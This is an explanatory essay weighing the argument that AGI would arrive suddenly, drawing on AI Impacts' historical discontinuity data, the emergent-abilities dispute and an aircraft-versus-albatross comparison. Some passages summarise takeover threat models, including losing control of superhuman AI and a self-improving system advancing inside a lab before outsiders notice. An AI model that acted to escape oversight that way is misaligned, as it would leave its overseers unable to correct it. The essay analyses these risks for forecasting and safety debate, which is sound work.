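# Would AGI arrive suddenly? The hard takeoff argument from discrete invention and large gains

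## What the argument claims and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across the range of fields humans can, including sciences nobody built it for. Researchers disagree about how abruptly its arrival would change the world. One short argument for an abrupt change goes like this:

1. Somebody will invent AGI at a particular time.
2. AGI will be far more capable than humans at the work that matters most.
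3. So the world will change suddenly at that time, from a world without AGI to one that AGI has transformed.

Line 1, the discrete-invention premise, excludes a history in which many small advances add up to AGI and nobody can say which year it arrived. Line 2 is the large-gains premise. Supporters of the argument can cite early aircraft, which carried more than any bird from the start.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on a date, a theory of intelligence or a particular design, but some of its wording is loose. "Far more capable than humans" could describe the first working AGI or what engineers have after ten years of refining it, and the large gain comes at the moment of invention only if the first system is already that capable. The phrase also compares AGI with humans alone, although people just before AGI will have whatever AI tools exist by then.

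The argument's plausibility also depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. (Language models did the primary drafting of that review, under human direction and fact-checking, so it is more useful as a survey of positions than as independent evidence for any of them.) The share of tasks that AI can do may rise gradually, with no noticeable change on the day it passes one half, so anyone who adopts this definition has partly denied the discrete-invention premise before looking at any evidence. Anyone who pictures AGI as a general learning mechanism has partly granted the premise, because an ability to master unfamiliar sciences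 is easier to imagine appearing all at once.

### Takeoff, hard and soft

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months to years, and a slow one takes decades to centuries.

A hard takeoff is so short or abrupt that institutions and rival projects cannot respond while it happens. A soft takeoff leaves them time to respond. "Hard" differs from Bostrom's "fast", which describes only how long a takeoff lasts, though people often treat the two as synonyms. An eighteen-month takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's terms, but it might be hard for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and soft for a competitor that trains a new model every six months.

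The end point of a takeoff is also unclear. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, complained in 2018 that Bostrom's "superintelligence" could mean surpassing people as they were at some fixed date or surpassing a standard that rivals keep raising. He preferred to ask whether a system could match an average engineer in at least one messy real-world science, and later whether it could stop anyone from deploying a competitor.

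If the first AGI is already far above human level, as the two-premise argument concludes, then AI spends no time at human level and the takeoff has no duration to measure. The argument instead implies a jump, or discontinuity, in which one advance puts a measure of progress well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

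### A jump to AGI, or an explosion after it

"Hard takeoff" often covers two separate claims, and people who use the phrase don't always make clear which they mean. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) names them sudden emergence and explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until an abrupt jump produces a transformative one. A wiki entry, *Sudden emergence*, describes this as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI". Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that AI capability shoots upwards once AGI exists.

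The distinction is easiest to follow in a spoken account by Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he described the "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for some time of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and image recognition for diagnosing disease, which don't transform the world much. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a single system appears that is about as smart as a person along most dimensions. Whether that system soon gives way to something radically smarter is a further question. Garfinkel complained that writers on AI risk had argued at length about the further question while treating the sudden arrival as background.

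He also sketched a gradual alternative, in which each year AI systems can do more of the tasks that people do. Individual systems also become more general, since generality comes in degrees, and they act more independently and over longer periods. Eventually one system can, in principle, do anything a person can. By then it may already outperform people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems will exist, some of which will already have had large effects on the world.

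In this story, the first AGI has a definite date and far exceeds humans at most things, yet nothing sudden happens to the world on the day it appears. So a defender of the two-premise argument must at least mean something stronger by "invent at a particular time" than that a first system exists.

The argument is about AGI emerging suddenly, and it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves AI and each advance helps produce the next. It claims more than Garfinkel's "brain in the box" scenario requires, because its large-gains premise places AGI beyond human level from the start. In Garfinkel's scenario, AGI arrives at about human level, and a further argument is needed to show that it would go beyond that.

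According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. That could happen even if AI had reached that point through small, well-publicised steps, so evidence for an explosion after AGI is not evidence for a sudden jump to it. "Hard takeoff" can refer to either, so a reader who hears that it has become more likely needs to know which is meant.

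The difference matters in practice because it affects how much warning people get. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual approach gives people time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, while a sudden one comes without much warning. Garfinkel similarly argued that if capable systems spread through the economy before AGI, their designers will probably see small safety failures before a catastrophic one. He compared this to climate change, where governments have handled a visible trend badly but are still much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

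### The dispute from 2008 to 2018

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the case for a hard takeoff in a 2008 essay. He called recursive self-improvement the biggest factor and the hardest to analyse, but said it was not the only one. He argued that the arrival of human intelligence had been a break with the past, and that it happened without any creature redesigning its own brain. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have similar gross anatomy, yet humans achieve enormously more. He took this as a slight hint that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

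He qualified this hint in three ways. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate, so the gap might be the sum of many changes. A literal missing gear could not explain the gap, because evolution had no half-built machine that lacked only one part. And possibly none of this applies to AI that programmers build. He also declined to put numbers on the trajectory of a takeoff.

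The same essay gives another reason to expect a jump, one closer to the discrete-invention premise. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at around two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky thought that hardware was far more advanced than anyone's understanding of how to use it for thinking. If so, whoever got AI right would be able to use all that idle capacity at once. This argument made more sense in 2008 than it does now. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Developers who already use hardware on that scale probably leave less of it idle, though a much better algorithm could still get a lot more out of existing machines.

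The economist Robin Hanson opposed Yudkowsky, and their debate fills a book. Hanson pictured AI as messy and made of many parts. If he is right, there may be no single insight whose discovery counts as the invention of AGI. He also read human history as a series of growth phases, each with a shorter doubling time than the one before.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a case for what he called slow takeoff, which he defined by the pace of economic growth. Some readers objected to the label because he had in mind a transition of only a few years, which could still be too short for institutions to respond. In the discussion that followed, Bensinger said he thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about whether takeoff would last months or years than about whether a system almost as good in every strategically relevant way would precede AGI. He suggested more tentatively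 that MIRI and Hanson perhaps disagreed about whether AGI would be a discrete software product, invented at a particular time and place. Christiano replied that he tended to side with Hanson on that point, though with much less confidence.

Bensinger's account shows where the two-premise argument can fail. Hanson disputes the premise that AGI will be a discrete invention. Christiano's objection applies even if both premises are true. Someone could invent AGI on a particular day, and it could be vastly better than an unaided human, but the invention would add little if its predecessor was nearly as good. The predecessor here means the best system available just before AGI, together with the people using it.

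The closest written statement of the two-premise argument is probably one that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put together to assess it. The group uses "starting high" to mean that the first working version of a technology already scores high on a measure that matters. One possible reason it lists for expecting this of AGI is that AGI would begin an especially novel class of technology. Another is that mature AGI would far exceed present capabilities, which might suggest that even a minimal AGI would have unusual impact. That last step assumes that what is true of mature AGI carries over to the first one. AI Impacts was unconvinced. It knew of no general tendency for technologies that matter greatly when mature to make larger jumps at their start, though it had not specifically looked for one, and it considered the whole question open.

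### Defenders and critics in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky is still the best-known defender of something like the argument. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The book's online supplement includes a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably."

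They offer two pictures of a threshold. One is nuclear fission. As uranium is added to a pile, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly. The reaction dies out if that number is below one but runs away if it is just above one, even though the ingredients are the same. The other picture is a missing piece, perhaps long-term memory or continuous learning, whose discovery makes everything else "click" and lets one laboratory's AI get far ahead of the others.

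Only the missing piece resembles the discrete-invention premise. In the fission analogy, the sudden change comes from adding a little more of what people already had, without any new invention. So Yudkowsky and Soares support the conclusion that change could be sudden, but part of their case doesn't depend on that premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they know little about where a threshold might lie. They note that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and wonder whether another increase of that size would be enough for AI. Their own figures show that this comparison is a weak guide. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, roughly a thousand times as many. Models had therefore already grown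 fourfold several times, and in their view that had not been enough. They also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

They say the book's main argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff. It requires only that AI keep improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. They do consider a very rapid, self-improving takeoff "decently likely" and cite that possibility as a reason to act early.

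Most other current arguments for a rapid takeoff rely on an explosive aftermath. In Sarma and colleagues' version, AI automates much of AI research, and the resulting feedback loop compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Their version does not use the two-premise argument.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that there would be a single abrupt change, but unlike most who share that doubt, they do not doubt that change could be fast. They write that the image of one transformative step change, set off by the introduction of human-level AGI, "could be inaccurate". If AI progress keeps accelerating, they think a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be more likely. They leave open whether the transformation would take months or decades. They also take seriously Arvind Narayanan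 and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and a pace to which societies can adapt.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is blunter in its rejection. It argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the statistician I. J. Good described one, and that progress has been rapid but largely continuous. This is weak evidence against an explosion, because a feedback loop that begins only when AI can do AI research would not be visible in the decades before, and Genewein and colleagues describe the automation of that research as having "only just begun". The continuity of progress is more relevant to whether AGI would emerge suddenly, because continuous progress tends to produce strong predecessors.

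*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, records another reason for doubt, which is that current progress is narrow, gradual and domain-specific, with no visible path to sudden human-level AGI. "Narrow" no longer fits frontier systems, which Sarma and colleagues describe as competent across coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Narrowness was never a good reason to rule out a sudden arrival anyway, because Garfinkel's brain in the box scenario also begins in a world of narrow systems. Broad systems that appear before AGI are a stronger reason to doubt a sudden arrival, because they make it harder for AGI to arrive without a near-equal. Other doubters in the same paper stress that developers will build advanced AI iteratively and can add controls at each stage as they learn. This supports a soft takeoff only if the stages are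 far enough apart for anyone to learn from them.

### Four questions for a judge of the argument

1. Sudden by what measure? The number of AGIs in existence must go from zero to one in a single step, and that is true of every invention and tells nobody anything. A jump in the share of scientific work that machines can do, or in the profit a firm can make from given resources, would be a different matter.
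2. Will somebody invent AGI at a particular time, in a sense strong enough to separate it from the systems just before it?
3. Will AGI be far more capable than humans at the work that matters most, and will that hold for the first version or only for a mature one?
4. If both premises are true, does a sudden change in the world follow? Christiano's near-equal predecessor is one way for the inference to fail. Slow adoption is another. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Newer forecasts have moved, and the wording of such questions shifts the answers by a decade or more, but a gap of 69 years is hard to put down to wording alone. Many of those researchers evidently expected a long interval between a machine that can do the work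 and a world in which machines do it.

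## How to decide whether a technology arrived suddenly

Whether a technology arrived suddenly depends on the measure chosen and how fast it was already rising. AI Impacts describes a way to quantify this in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A researcher chooses a measure that people care about, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collects its record values over time. For each new record, the researcher estimates how fast the record had been rising, projects that rate to the new record's date, and divides the excess over the projected value by the earlier yearly gain. The result is the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

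In an example from AI Impacts, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the record had been rising by two units a year. On that trend, it would now be 610. A new development reaches 800, and the extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so this counts as a 95-year jump. AI Impacts disregards jumps of less than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. By this measure, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend in one day hasn't jumped, although people at the time would probably call the change sudden.

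Chess is a real but messier case. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts at first found that these ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, the group later dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years, well under its ten-year threshold. Part of that gain came from the test equipment. The association seems to have introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points.

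The general trend in the ratings also has no notable break in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This is only indirect evidence, because Deep Blue ran on its own special machine.

Several steps in the procedure require judgement. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is either a straight line or steady percentage growth unless it is very clearly something else, and it recognises a new, faster trend only after two surprising advances in a row. These choices can greatly change the result. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If we assume steady percentage growth, it came about 400 years early. But the growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Partly for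 this reason, a researcher at AI Impacts also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend and isn't just a stray point in noisy data.

### What the historical survey found

AI Impacts applied this procedure to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the group, reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred years, according to the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). Only 14 of the 39 were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can break records on several measures.

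| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
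| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

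Some of these jumps came from steady progress that had to pass a threshold before it counted. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years by 1919, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range, so the first crossing added all those years of speed gains to the record at once. The missile is a purer example because it flies unpowered for most of its journey and so has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross at all. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted that jump.

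Other jumps seem to have come more from unusual customers than from new technology. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of around one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

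How common are jumps, then? The survey gives several answers, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

- 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump somewhere in their history.
- The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year. Over twenty years that comes to roughly a 2% chance.
- On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from them.

The yearly rate is low partly because some trends go back thousands of years, with long stretches of little progress and poor data. It is the right figure for estimating the chance that AI will jump next year. The 14% should probably get more weight in estimating whether the progress that takes AI past human level will come in one step.

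Grace wrote that the results made large jumps look more common than she had thought, though still not that common. This affects how to read AI Impacts' verdict on AGI, which relied on an "extremely low" base rate (how often something happens across comparable cases). Grace introduced that verdict in *Will AI see sudden progress?* in 2018, when the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years.

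The survey also found that jumps often marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

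### Where the cases came from

The survey doesn't show how often an arbitrary technology jumps, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped. The group collected around ninety suggestions from friends, readers and social media. It also searched for images of abrupt graphs, and Discover reported that the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. It then studied the suggestions for which it could find data, leaving about fifty unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts acknowledges that this selection method skews the collection heavily towards large jumps, and it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

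The ten events are also not fully independent, because four of them are records for crossing the Atlantic, and any new vehicle or cable needs a minimum range to cross an ocean. A survey with fewer ocean crossings and more engines might have found fewer jumps. But AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends for only part of their history.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere, used a less selective sample of 50 technologies that he considered roughly randomly chosen. He estimated the chance that a technology shows a big jump at some point at between 8% (4 of the 50) and 24% (12 of the 50). Both figures are below AI Impacts' 32%, as one would expect if its bounties attracted examples with big jumps, but they are not tiny.

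In the survey, jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, which counts against a jump in AI. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. People can make a single feature extreme by sacrificing others, as the builders of the Paris Gun did, but this is harder with the thing they ultimately want. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, but two trends are very few, and both measure narrow skills.

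### Why moves from zero to one don't count

AI Impacts deliberately excludes the sudden change that occurs whenever a new product is first made. For example, when a factory built the first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The earlier yearly gain was zero, so dividing the jump by it makes the jump infinitely large.

The exclusion covers the number of AGIs and any other measure defined in terms of AGI, such as the number of scientific papers by AGIs. To claim a jump in the useful sense, a supporter of the hard takeoff argument has to name a measure that was already changing before AGI existed.

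The measure also has to be broad enough. AI Impacts expects the distance one can travel per dollar to be jumpier for a Xootr scooter than for scooters in general, and jumpier for scooters than for all means of transport. For AI, the measures might range from the research problems that one company's model can solve, to those that any AI can solve, to those that people and machines can solve together. A new system could cause a large jump in the narrowest measure but barely change the broadest, which is the one that determines how much the world changes.

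Nuclear weapons suggest that the exclusion needn't be unfair to inventions that really are new. The procedure ignores the energy released by fission weapons, which rose from zero in 1945. But explosive power per kilogram already had about a thousand years of history, and on that measure the bomb is the largest robust jump since 1800. An invention that matters usually improves something people were already trying to improve by other means.

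### One bomb, two verdicts

The same weapons also show how far a verdict depends on the measure. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to do the same job, divided by the explosive's own weight. In Grace's round figures, this ratio doubled twice in roughly a thousand years, from about 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, a further eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the earlier rate. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses AI Impacts' full data, puts the jump at around seven thousand years of progress at past rates, and other ways of drawing the trend still gave more than three thousand.

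Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, questioned measuring explosives by energy per kilogram, since the aim might be to explode things cheaply. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead on energy per kilogram, but early ones cost more than TNT for the same energy. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 at 1920 prices, while each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000.

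The price evidence is weak. The TNT figure covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figure includes the rest of the bomb, and AI Impacts had no long price series from which to calculate a jump. Price per ton of explosive also leaves out delivery. At ten tons a load, dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would take two thousand flights, whereas one aircraft could drop the nuclear equivalent. The total cost of destroying a city, including bombers and crews, might well have fallen suddenly even if the price of explosives did not.

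Similarly, suppose the first AGI could do an excellent engineer's work but needed a warehouse full of processors. What machines can do regardless of price might then jump, while what they can do per dollar stayed close to its trend. The effect on the economy would depend mostly on the price, but the capability would matter more to a government willing to pay whatever it took to design one weapon.

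### When steady progress crosses a threshold

Smooth technical progress could still produce a sudden change in what people get from it. Boats might improve a little every year until, one year, they are good enough to reach the next island. If AI has a threshold like that, perhaps when it can run a research project without help, a smooth trend in its abilities would give us little reason to expect its effects to be gradual.

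AI Impacts replies that people notice large potential gains and spend money to reach them. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500, and today's guns fire at 100. Manufacturers will pay for research and accept higher production costs, up to nearly a hundred times the current cost. When the better gun arrives, the speed of guns jumps, but the price is also much higher, so the value of buying one doesn't jump. On this reasoning, measures of value should change more smoothly than technical measures, and the cost of the first nuclear weapons is at least consistent with that.

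AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well evidence supports it. The argument assumes that people can see the gain in advance and know what to spend money on. With nuclear weapons, people did not see the gain early enough. In a second post, Grace (2015) noted that America tried to build the bomb almost as soon as anyone realised it was feasible, which suggests that it was already worth building when physicists discovered the possibility. AI companies openly aim at AGI, so the potential gain is no secret. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, these companies may spend their money on the wrong research and leave most of the gain to whoever finds the idea.

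Human level is the obvious candidate for a threshold, because an AI slightly worse than a human worker might earn nothing and one slightly better might take the job. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and that a machine's advantage over any one of them varies from task to task. An employer choosing between one person and one machine would face a single threshold, but an economy with millions of workers and tasks would cross many small ones at different times. This seems right for ordinary jobs, but it is less convincing for work in which a human has to check every step, because removing the last human could speed up the rest of the work all at once.

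### The dispute over emergent abilities

People began making an argument of this kind about language models in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Many readers took this as evidence that AI abilities can appear without warning.

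Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its score is *p* to the tenth power. When *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from under 1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the arithmetic problems, the improvement looked much smoother. In a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

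Later work didn't fully support either side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training, instead of by size. On some tasks, models did better than guessing only once their prediction error fell below a certain level. This pattern remained with smoother scores, so scoring rules can't explain every case. Schaeffer and other colleagues also found in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast, partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, and those probabilities don't change with scale in a simple way.

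The dispute matters less to the two-premise argument than it first seems to. A harsh scoring rule can be the right one, since a user who needs a correct sum gains nothing from one that is nearly correct. A useful ability can therefore appear suddenly even if a more lenient rule would show gradual improvement. But the graphs in these papers plot ability against the size or training of a model, not against time. If the computation in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then an ability that appears over a tenfold increase takes about twenty months. Each of these abilities was also narrow, and many narrow abilities that appear at different sizes can add up to a fairly smooth rise in what models can do overall.

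### Does a base rate apply to AGI at all?

All of this assumes that we can learn something about AGI from ships and explosives. Rob Bensinger and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah debated that assumption in a written discussion among AI researchers in September 2021.

Shah proposed starting from the historical rate of jumps. If about one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, he would give a new technology about a 5% chance of making one, then adjust as he learned how it worked. He assumed the one-in-twenty figure for the sake of argument. He saw no detail about AI that should move him far from the historical rate.

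Bensinger tested this with a story about a bomb. In 1800, an alien announces that entirely new physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy cities. Bensinger asked how likely it is that the first such bomb will also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. He thought the history of boat and building sizes was nearly worthless here because the answer depends on how the bomb works, and even a little uncertain physics would be a better guide. Similarly, he said that to estimate the effect of the first AI that can do science as well as people, one should think about scientific reasoning and what it makes possible, not about the first steam engine. He compared using a general base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not have your book because most shops don't sell books. He knew of no physical mechanism that could force the first version of everything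 to be unimpressive.

Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" should change the estimate a lot, though he wouldn't discard history even then. He compared the question to a claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. Most people don't, so you should give the claim less than a 10% chance, but you should raise that sharply if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He thought that people hadn't yet learned anything comparable about AI, since nobody had shown him that general intelligence differs from what neural networks already do in the way that fission differs from gunpowder.

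Both of them accepted that knowledge of a mechanism outweighs a base rate, but they disagreed about whether anyone has that knowledge for AGI. Bensinger's story makes his side look stronger than it is, because the alien supplies the crucial fact. In place of that fact, Bensinger offered the example of humans, who have general intelligence and can do particle physics although nothing in their evolution required it. This is good evidence that general intelligence is possible and powerful, but much weaker evidence about how far AGI will surpass its predecessor, and a jump depends on that gap. Still, an answer would come from knowledge of the mechanism, as it does in the story. When physicists on the Manhattan Project worried about igniting the atmosphere, they calculated how fast the reaction would lose energy, and a list of earlier weapons would not have helped them.

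Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, argued that history is also evidence about people. It suggests that great leaps of insight are rare and that people tend to exaggerate how much a new technology differs from the old one. Bensinger answered that you can't work out a bomb's yield from either fact. He is right, but the two-premise argument includes a separate claim about how people will arrive at AGI, and the rarity of great leaps is evidence about that claim.

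Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that startups constantly claim to be about to revolutionise an industry, and that many have a plausible story about the physics. If a plausible mechanism were enough to raise a claim's probability above 5%, he didn't see how he could avoid believing far too many such claims. This is a reason to keep using a base rate until somebody can describe the mechanism in enough detail to test it.

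A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* also disputed the 5%, citing Sempere's list of technologies to argue that the true base rate for big jumps was much higher. Shah replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the AGI question is about a jump at a specific point, around human level, in a field that has had sixty years of effort and where the easiest discoveries have probably been made. The jump would also have to be far larger than most of those on the list. For these reasons he would put the probability well below 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

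Shah is right to narrow the question to a jump at human level, which is one point among many on the curve. But people who expect a jump there usually give a reason for that location, and if the reason is good, the jump is more likely there than at other points, which weakens part of his argument. A few per cent seems a fair starting probability for a large jump at human level. It should be much higher for anyone who can name a mechanism that would increase intelligence as abruptly as fission increased explosive power, and who can explain why weaker versions of it wouldn't already be in use.

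## Early aircraft and birds: what the comparison shows

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four short flights in a machine with an engine and a pilot aboard. People had wanted to do this for centuries, but powered flight arrived at a definite time. The first aircraft, the Wright Flyer, also lifted far more than any bird can. The argument by analogy is that AGI may likewise arrive at a definite time and exceed human intelligence from its first day.

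It isn't clear who first compared early aircraft with birds by load. AI Impacts discussed a similar comparison, by width, when it set out the case that technologies can start high on some measure. It noted that the first plane did not go very far, fast or high but was already 40 feet wide, and that engineers had not first built machines "only slightly larger than albatrosses". It answered that such measures tend to be unimportant. That is fair for width, which nobody was paying for, but people do pay to move heavy things, so load is a better example and should be tested separately.

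### The Flyer and the albatross in numbers

The wandering albatross is a good bird to compare with an aircraft because it has the largest wingspan of any living bird and biologists have tracked its flights closely. Most of the Flyer's figures below come from AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020), which takes its weights and distances from Wikipedia. Most of the albatross's figures come from *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020), and its daily distance comes from *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight* (Chu, 2017).

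| Measure | Wright Flyer, 1903 | Large birds |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 64 kg, including the pilot | A few kilograms (large eagles) |
| Speed over the ground | 3 to 4.4 metres a second | 12 metres a second on average, about 24 at most (albatross) |
| Distance | 260 metres | Nearly 500 miles in a day (albatross) |
| Endurance | 59 seconds | Up to about 18 hours in a day, judging by distance and average speed (albatross) |
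| Mass moved times distance, per unit of energy | 0.022 to 0.061 kilogram-metres per joule | 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule (albatross) |
| Control in wind | The pilot could steer and balance, but a gust wrecked the parked machine that day | The albatross gains energy from the wind |

The Flyer could carry 64 kilograms, the difference between its maximum take-off weight of 338 kilograms and its empty weight of 274 kilograms. The pilot accounted for nearly all of that load. The figure for eagles is rough, but a more precise one wouldn't change the comparison, because the Flyer's load was five times the body weight of the heaviest wandering albatross. Aircraft could therefore carry far more than birds from the start.

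The Flyer led on nothing else in the table. Its listed speed somewhat understates its performance, because it was flying into a strong wind. The brothers' telegram home reported a wind of 21 miles an hour and an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour, or nearly 14 metres a second. That is roughly an albatross's speed, but the Flyer kept it up for less than a minute.

The Flyer used far more energy than an albatross to cover the same distance. AI Impacts estimated from the engine's power that the Flyer burned fuel at a rate of 25 to 49 kilowatts, while a 1904 report in a Minneapolis newspaper implies about 55. At its ground speed of 4.4 metres a second, the Flyer travelled between 8 and 18 centimetres per kilojoule of fuel. By Fernandez's estimate, an albatross uses about 50 watts in flight and travels 240 metres per kilojoule. The Flyer was much heavier, so a fairer measure multiplies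 distance by the total mass moved, including the machine or bird itself. On that measure, the albatross was still between 23 and 136 times as efficient. Using the Flyer's airspeed instead of its ground speed roughly triples its efficiency, but the albatross is still at least seven times as efficient.

The albatross owes much of this to a way of flying that the Wrights could not imitate. It makes S-shaped turns near the sea's surface, where wind speed increases with height. According to *New research unlocks clues about the iconic flight of the wandering albatross* (2022), the bird extracts energy from the wind by climbing while facing upwind and descending while facing downwind. It also uses small updrafts from the waves. The wind therefore supplies most of the energy, and the bird flaps only occasionally.

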